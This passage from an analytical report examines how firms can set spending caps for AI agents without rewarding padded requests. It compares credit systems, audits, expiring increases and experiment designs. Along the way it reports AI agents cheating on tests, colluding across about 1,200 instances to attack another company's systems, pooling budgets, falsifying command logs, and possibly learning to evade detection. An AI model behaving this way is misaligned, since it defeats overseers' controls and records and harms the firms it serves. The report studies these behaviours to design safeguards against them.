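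Bids in this game had no effect on the capacity available in later rounds, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents pad their requests to get a larger cap. It does show that agents can adjust their demands for strategic reasons. Having to pay also limits the bids. An agent that pays nothing for its requests gains by asking for more, whatever the others ask for, so its requests have no natural limit. Ten agents competing for shares of a free central budget could all inflate their requests tenfold and end up with the same shares, while the firm would conclude that it needed a much bigger budget.

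An observer couldn't tell from a log of requests whether an agent was inflating its need or forecasting badly, but could tell from how the requests changed in response to a reward. The agents Lin and colleagues tested usually underestimated their needs when nothing depended on the estimate. If such an agent began to overestimate once its estimates set its cap, poor forecasting alone would not explain the change.

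### Gaming the measure and pooling the budget

Adaptive caps depend on a measurement, and there is good evidence that agents game measurements. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same agent software. Cheating meant exploiting flaws in the test or using methods the task ruled out. METR cautions that the wording of tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

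METR tried to estimate the length of software task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. If a firm set each agent's cap in proportion to a score like this, the same agent could receive a cap at least 23 times as large if testers counted cheating as success rather than failure.

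METR also warns that if future models misbehave less visibly, they may have learned to evade detection. A firm that raised an agent's cap because its latest version had a cleaner record would have to consider the same possibility.

A cap on each agent also assumes that the agents work separately. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the software that scored them.

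The agents also pooled their budgets. Some recruited agents that had little budget left for their own tasks, persuading them to run experiments that would help the group but could ruin the recruits' own work. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

If a firm gives ten agents $100 a day each, a joint scheme could spend $1,000 a day without any agent exceeding its limit. Agents about to run out of budget may be the easiest to recruit, because they have little left to lose. Each agent's record would show only a small part of the scheme, so it might not look bad enough on its own to trigger a lower cap.

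The incident also makes a firm's ability to read its agents' logs less of an advantage. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents made the record show a different command from the one they ran, though only on a small scale. A firm should therefore compare an agent's log with records that the agent can't alter, such as bank statements. The agents in this incident were trying to get a passing score, not a larger allowance, so their conduct is evidence that agents can pool resources but not that they pad their requests.

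### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test could put agents in charge of purchasing for a simulated firm for eight weeks. The experimenters would write the list of necessary purchases, most days needing $40 and a few needing $600, so they would know the true need on every day. Padding would be whatever the agent spent beyond that. They would assign agents at random to one of these arrangements:

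- **Fixed cap.** The agent has $100 a day throughout.
- **Linked cap.** The cap starts at $100 and doubles after any week in which the agent uses at least 80% of it, and the agent knows this.
- **Unlinked cap.** The cap copies the path of an agent in the linked group, and the agent knows that its own spending can't change it.

The comparison between the linked and unlinked groups matters most. A larger allowance can raise spending by itself, but both groups have the same caps. Poor forecasting and ordinary inefficiency would also affect both groups about equally. If the linked group spends more, the prospect of raising the cap would therefore have to be the cause.

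If agents pad strategically, they should pad more when busy days are common and stop in the final week, when there is no later cap to raise. The experimenters could also vary how much of the waste they deduct from the agent's score, which would show how large a deduction is needed to stop the padding.

Separate versions of the experiment would test how the habit arises. Testing newly started agents that know the rule would show whether current models plan to pad without practice. Testing agents that start without knowing the rule and keep notes over several eight-week periods would show whether agents learn the habit on the job. To test whether training produces it, the experimenters would reward agents for completed orders over many such periods and measure padding before and after. They could study copying by repeatedly replacing whichever agents have the smallest budgets and checking whether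 waste per agent grows.

The test would need far more than five runs per group. If 10% of agents padded in the unlinked group and 20% in the linked one, it would need about 200 agents per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If none of the 200 linked agents padded, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the true rate for that model and kind of work.

Testing for trust farming needs a different comparison. Every agent would start with a low cap, and a supplier would offer each one the same small bribe. Half would know that a clean record leads to a higher cap, and the other half would know that their cap will never change. If the first half refused the bribe more often, they would be protecting their records to get the higher cap. That could be honest ambition, so the experimenters would then raise their caps and offer them a larger bribe. Some agents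 might accept it only because it was larger, so the experimenters would make the same offer to agents that had started with the high cap.

An agent might also recognise the simulation and behave better than it would in a real firm. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. A firm could reduce this problem by testing the linked and unlinked caps on its real purchasing, with a ceiling of $200 a day per agent under both. Ten agents could then lose at most $6,000 during a three-day detection lag.

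## Which rules let a cap grow without rewarding manufactured need?

Until someone runs that experiment, a firm has to assume that its agents might pad their use or farm trust, and look for a rule that makes both pointless. A rule can discourage padding by changing the terms of the condition for it, dV > sW. If the cap ignores the agent's own spending, the agent can't raise it by wasting resources. A rule can also make the agent bear more of the waste, which raises s, or make a bigger cap less valuable, which lowers V. Researchers have built or modelled all of these, though mostly for people and computers rather than AI agents.

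### Settling the figures before the run

The task-fitted cap that Chen and colleagues built goes furthest in taking the cap out of the agent's reach. Before any real work, the controlling software studies harmless runs of the same kind of task by the same model. For each task it notes the most tokens that any one subtask needed, then finds the level that covers 95% of tasks. It adjusts this reference figure by testing it on tasks left out of the calculation. Each subtask then receives

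grant = 1.02 × the larger of the reference figure and the first request's maximum size

The software freezes the reference figure, the 2% margin and the list of subtasks before the run. It also keeps a permanent record of which subtasks have received their grant, so an agent gets no more tokens by renaming a subtask or continuing under a new identity than by retrying it. If a grant doesn't fit within the remaining budget, the software rejects it rather than reducing it. The recovery pool holds 10% of the total and allows at most three attempts per job.

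Chen and colleagues tested this on 127 tasks, mostly simulated customer service for airlines, shops, telecoms and banks. The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks but no grants. The table gives average tokens per task with Qwen3.8-Flash under the heaviest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without grants | Tokens with grants | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
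| Misleading text that stays in the agent's history | 274,700 | 212,800 | Down 14 points |
| One enormous tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | Down 3 points |
| Repeated false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | Up 5 points |

The grants had almost no downside when there was no attack, and they helped most against the attack that caused the most waste. The changes of 3 and 5 points are about four and six tasks, so they may be chance. The 14-point loss under that attack, from 57% of tasks finished without grants to 43% with them, is less likely to be chance. It happened because some legitimate jobs ran out of tokens.

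Across the three attacks, the agent finished 55 to 64% of tasks with the recovery pool but only 21 to 31% without it. Recovery used 19 to 39% of the pool, depending on the attack, counting both interrupted and uninterrupted runs. A one-time grant therefore seems to need a small reserve that the agent's actions cannot refill.

These attacks came from outsiders who fed the agent bad data, and nobody tested an agent that acted to get a bigger grant. Such an agent couldn't raise its grant during a run, but the reference figure comes from earlier runs of the same model. If the model padded those runs, every later grant would be too large. A firm could avoid this by calibrating on runs in which the agent had nothing to gain from a high figure.

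For the purchasing agent, the equivalent is a signal that other parts of the firm produce, such as the order book or the maintenance log. But the signal isn't really external if the agent keeping the log takes advice from the purchasing agent. An outside fraudster could also place a large order with the firm to raise the cap, then send false invoices on the day it rises.

### Credits for lending, charges for borrowing

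A firm that can't find an outside signal can make use cost the agent something. Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues, in *Dynamic Proportional Sharing*, describe the difficulty for shared computers. Fixed shares give users no reason to lie about their needs, but they waste capacity when needs vary, and shares that follow need are hard to design when users are strategic. Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023), in *Karma*, propose a system of credits:

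- The system guarantees each user part of an equal share and puts the rest in a common pool.
- In every round, each user receives free credits for the part of its share that went into the pool.
- A user that needs less than its guaranteed part lends the remainder, and earns one credit for each unit that somebody borrows.
- Borrowing a unit costs one credit.
- When there isn't enough to go round, the user with the most credits gets the next unit.

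Suppose three users share six units of memory. Each has a share of two units, one of which is guaranteed. Each starts with six credits and receives one free credit per round. Each needs ten units over five rounds, but at different times.

| Round | Units for A | Units for B | Units for C | A's credits after | B's credits after | C's credits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
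| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In round one, A's free credit raises its balance from six to seven, and borrowing two units beyond its guaranteed one lowers it to five. In round two, A borrows two units again, and B and C each earn a credit for lending them. C lends again in round three. In round four everyone needs memory, and C gets all three units in the pool because it has the most credits.

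By the end, each user has received eight units and has eight credits. If the system had ignored earlier rounds and divided the memory in each round as evenly as requests allowed, A would have received ten units and C only five.

If A had padded its request in round three by claiming its guaranteed unit without needing it, it would have finished with one credit fewer and no extra useful memory. Vuppalapati and colleagues prove more generally that a user can't increase the useful resources it receives by overstating its need in any round. The extra units use up credits or prevent the user from earning them, and they leave other users with a stronger claim later.

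A user that knew everyone's future demands could gain up to 50% by understating its need at the right moment. But a user whose forecast is wrong can lose a factor of (n + 2)/2, where n is the number of users, or a factor of six when there are ten. Few users would take that risk.

### What the credits don't protect

The proofs assume that users are selfish but don't lie merely to hurt others, and that nobody ever runs out of credits. They also cover only the case with no guaranteed share, so strictly they don't apply to the example above. The most important assumption for a firm is that users gain nothing from units beyond their real need. This is reasonable for a program that needs a certain amount of memory, but a fraudster who controls the purchasing agent can use every dollar, so the theorem doesn't protect against theft.

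The credits also don't limit exposure. The system gives users a huge starting balance so that they don't run out. With 100 users who each have a share of 100 units, 10 trillion credits would last about 31 years even at the highest possible demand. Credits therefore determine who goes first but never stop anyone. If ten agents shared $1,000 a day under these rules and nine of them used $40 each, the tenth could take the remaining $640 every day. Its exposure over three days would be $1,920, more than a fixed cap of $600 would allow.

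Giving every idle unit to any agent that asks is ideal when agents share a machine, but expensive when they share a bank account. The credits remove an agent's reason to pad its requests, but they give it little reason to save when no other agent is short of money.

New agents are another weak point. A user who joins later starts with the average number of credits. This is fair to newcomers, but it lets an agent that has spent its balance create a helper with a fresh one. To prevent this, the firm would have to deduct the helper's credits from its parent's balance, as it would with a budget.

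Agents also need a later chance to spend the credits they save, so an agent that the firm will soon replace has no reason to save them. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) studies a version in which people bid their credits, and recommends such systems where the sharing repeats often and has no foreseeable end.

A rule that makes honesty the best strategy doesn't guarantee that agents will be honest. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) included a sealed-bid auction in which truthful bidding is provably best, and found that truthfulness depended on the model. Bidding for budgets is also still mostly hypothetical. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes bidding for tokens as an opportunity that will emerge as agent systems grow.

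A simpler version makes requests take effort instead of charging for use. *On the Value of Influence Activities for Capital Budgeting* (Laux, 2005) models a manager who always wants a project approved but enjoys running a good one more than a bad one. If approval requires tedious work, such as presentations and financial analyses, the manager will do it only when the project is good enough. The requirement also encourages the manager to find out how good the project is before arguing for it.

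Requiring a written proposal discourages unneeded requests only if writing it is a burden. An AI agent can write a long proposal for a few cents, so the firm would have to charge it some other way, perhaps by deducting $20 from its allowance for each request. If the firm loses 30 cents for each dollar of orders blocked, and the agent's score counts that loss, the agent would pay $20 to release $500 of orders, which saves $150, but not to release $50, which saves $15. A fee that is too high would deter some worthwhile requests.

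### A fixed total with moving shares

The firm can also let one agent's cap rise only when another's falls. If ten agents share $1,000 a day this way, the purchasing agent can cover a busy day with money the other nine don't need, and the firm's total exposure stays at $1,000. Agents also have a reason to point out when another exaggerates its needs, because their own caps can shrink as a result.

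Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, tested moving shares on a team of agents that write code in four phases: planning, dividing up the work, writing and revising. A separate controller, which is also a language model, estimates how many tokens each phase needs to reach about half of its possible quality and how many to reach 90%. From these it draws a curve:

quality from a phase = a × (1 − e^(−b × budget))

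Here a is the best result the phase could reach and b is how quickly it gets there as spending rises. Each extra dollar brings less improvement than the one before. A standard calculation then divides the budget so that the last dollar brings the same improvement in every funded phase, and a phase whose first dollar would bring less than that gets nothing.

On 150 programming tasks, the team using this calculation kept 94.4% of its quality with half the money it spent when it had no limit. When the controller divided the same budget without the calculation, the team kept 88.1%. With 80% of the money, the figures were 98.1% and 94.3%. The agents ran on older models, GPT-4o and its smaller version. On a set of questions that needed three phases, an equal split did about as well as the calculation, so the advantage depends on how uneven the needs are.

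In this design, the controller estimates each phase's needs, so the phases don't submit claims. If each phase supplied its own curve, it could claim a larger b or a and take money from the others. Firms already have this problem. Laux notes a widespread concern among economists that managers' lobbying for funds leads firms to put money in the wrong places.

Collusion undermines the other safeguard, rivals watching each other. If the ten agents work together, nine can understate their needs so that the tenth receives most of the $1,000 for a joint scheme. None of them complains, and the total stays the same. Karma limits this to some extent, since no group of users can gain by overstating demand, and a group that understates it can at most double its useful resources. But the theorem behind these limits assumes each member has ordinary needs of its own, and it covers only how much the group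 receives, not how the group uses it.

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that agents that learn can drift into collusion without communicating, and that the standard definitions of a collusion-proof rule don't cover this. A ceiling on each agent's share limits how much a group can concentrate in one agent, but not how much its members can use in parallel.

### Increases that expire

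A temporary increase is worth less to an agent than a permanent one, so padding to win it is less likely to be worthwhile. Under the doubling rule, three weeks of padding secured an $800 cap that could last indefinitely. If any increase instead lapses after a week and the cap returns to $100, the agent can waste $280 in the first week to get a $200 cap in the second, but then it has to start again.

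Raising the cap from $100 to $200 lets the agent spend another $100 on a busy day, which saves $30. If the firm charges the agent for all $280 of the waste, the agent would need more than nine busy days in that week to come out ahead, which is impossible. If the firm charges it for a tenth of the waste, or $28, one busy day is enough. An agent that is charged nothing will still pad its spending, so expiry works best alongside some charge for waste.

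Expiry also limits exposure, but only if the increase is shorter than the detection lag. With a three-day lag, raising a daily cap from $100 to $600 for one day gives an exposure of $600 + $100 + $100 = $800. A two-day increase gives $1,300, and an increase of three days or more gives $1,800, the same as a permanent $600 cap.

Several of the systems described above let cap increases expire. Chen and colleagues' software returns a subtask's unused tokens to the general pool after checking the work. Karma recalculates every user's allocation each round, and the coding agents in Gao and Peng's experiment lost their extra turns at the end of the task.

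If the firm renews an increase because the agent used it, the agent has to keep spending until the last day to keep it, much like the federal agencies that rush to use up their budgets in September. The firm should therefore ignore how much of the last increase the agent spent when deciding whether to grant the next one.

### Audits of some increases

A firm can also let the agent ask for more and sometimes audit whether the request was honest. Harris and Raviv (1996), in *The Capital Budgeting Process*, study managers who know more about their projects than headquarters does. In their solution, the manager starts with a spending limit and can raise it only under the threat of an audit. Firms still invest too little when capital is highly productive and too much when it isn't.

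Suppose the firm checks a random share q of requests before paying. An agent that makes a false request gains G if nobody checks and loses P if somebody does. A false request pays when

(1 − q) × G > q × P, or q < G/(G + P)

If a false increase is worth $500 to the agent and getting caught costs it $2,000, the firm has to check more than a fifth of requests to deter it. If getting caught costs only $100, the firm has to check more than five-sixths. An agent may have very little to lose, so random audits may deter it much less than they deter a manager. If a check catches a false request only half the time, the required rate doubles, and with a $100 penalty even checking every request isn't enough.

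Random checks are useful when there are too many requests to check them all. The purchasing agent rarely needs $600, so a manager could check every request for that amount against the maintenance log. The firm could keep random checks for small orders, and software that the agent can't read should choose which orders to check.

Malenko (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting*, extends Harris and Raviv's model to a manager who proposes many projects over time. The manager wants to spend too much because running larger projects is rewarding in itself. Under certain conditions, the best arrangement combines a spending account for small projects with audits of larger ones. Headquarters tops up the account at a steady rate, and the manager spends from it without asking. Headquarters audits every project above a set size, pays for it in full if the manager's claim is true, and punishes the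 manager if the claim is false.

The account discourages overspending because a dollar wasted today isn't available for a better project next month. An audit discourages overspending by itself, so an audited project changes neither the account nor the manager's normal spending power. Approval of one large project therefore doesn't lead to a larger budget for the next. Headquarters audits large projects even when the account could cover them, because paying for them from the account would drain it and distort later decisions.

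A manager could try to avoid the audit by splitting a large project into small ones, but would then have to pay for them from the account. The same arrangement would suit the purchasing agent, which could draw on a small account for everyday supplies and send any order above $100 to a person or a separate system that checks whether the machine is really broken. Each check costs something, and a forged record can still defeat it.

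### Payment for verified results

A cap can also rise with what the agent achieves. In Malenko's model, when headquarters can observe what projects turn out to be worth, the best arrangement tops up the manager's account according to performance. In the system built by Chen and colleagues, an agent gets the budget for its next subtask only after the software confirms in the business's own records, such as an order database, that the last one is complete. The agent's claim to have finished doesn't count, and the agent never sees the exact test the software applies.

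Suppose the purchasing agent's cap rises and falls with its confirmed orders per dollar spent. On an ordinary day, the agent fills four orders for $40, or one for every $10. If it pads its spending to $80 without filling more orders, that drops to one for every $20, so padding lowers its cap.

A purchasing agent can double its score by splitting four orders into eight. It can also put off buying a $500 machine part, because one expensive order would worsen its average. If the firm let the department that needs the goods say what each delivery was worth, agents in that department would have a reason to overrate a purchasing agent that treats them well. A measure of results can also be unintentionally wrong by a large factor, as METR found when its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating.

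Confirming each step also doesn't guarantee that the whole job succeeds, so Chen and colleagues judge the final outcome separately. If an agent earns money for each confirmed step, it does well by completing the steps that are easiest to confirm.

Past results per dollar are also a poor guide to what the next dollar would achieve. The purchasing agent may spend its $40 extremely well and have no use for another $60. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's calculation avoids this problem by comparing the value of the last dollar in each phase instead of the average. The firm would have to measure that value for a whole department, for instance with a randomised trial like the Turkish bank's.

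### Five rules for the purchasing agent

The table compares rules for the agent that needs $40 on an ordinary day and $600 on a busy one, with a three-day detection lag. The record-following cap rises to $600 after the 540 clean days that the rule of three calls for. The last rule sets the cap at $600 on days that the firm's own calendar marks as busy and $100 on all others.

| Rule | Unmet need on a busy day | Exposure over three days | Gain from padding |
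|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of $100 | $500 | $300 | None |
| Fixed cap of $600 | $0 | $1,800 | None |
| Doubling after a week of 80% use | $500 for an honest agent; $0 after three weeks of padding | $300 at first; $38,400 after seven weeks of padding | Cap grows 128-fold in seven weeks |
| Record-following cap | $500 for 540 days, then $0 | $300, then $1,800 | None, but a patient thief can farm trust |
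| $100, with one-day rises to $600 set by the calendar | $0 if the calendar lists the day; otherwise $500 | $800 if at most one rise falls within the lag | None if the agent can't change the calendar |

The doubling rule does worst at its own purpose, raising the cap for agents that need more. An honest agent with one busy day a week spends $240 over the other six days and $100 on the busy one. This is 49% of its weekly allowance, so the cap never rises, and the agent can't get enough money for the busy day unless it pads its spending.

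A record-following cap can combine slow promotion with fast demotion, which removes a misbehaving agent sooner once somebody notices. But it still ends with the same exposure as a fixed $600 cap and leaves the agent short of funds for a year and a half.

Compared with the fixed $100 cap, the calendar rule raises exposure by $500 and saves $150 on each busy day. Even if every thief waited for a marked day, the rule would be worth having if there were more than 3.3 busy days per episode of misuse, while the fixed $600 cap would need more than ten. Two marked days in a row would raise the exposure to $1,300. The rule's value also depends on how many busy days the firm can foresee. A large order has a due date, but a machine breaks without warning, so somebody other than the purchasing agent has to be able to add a breakdown to the calendar on the day it happens.
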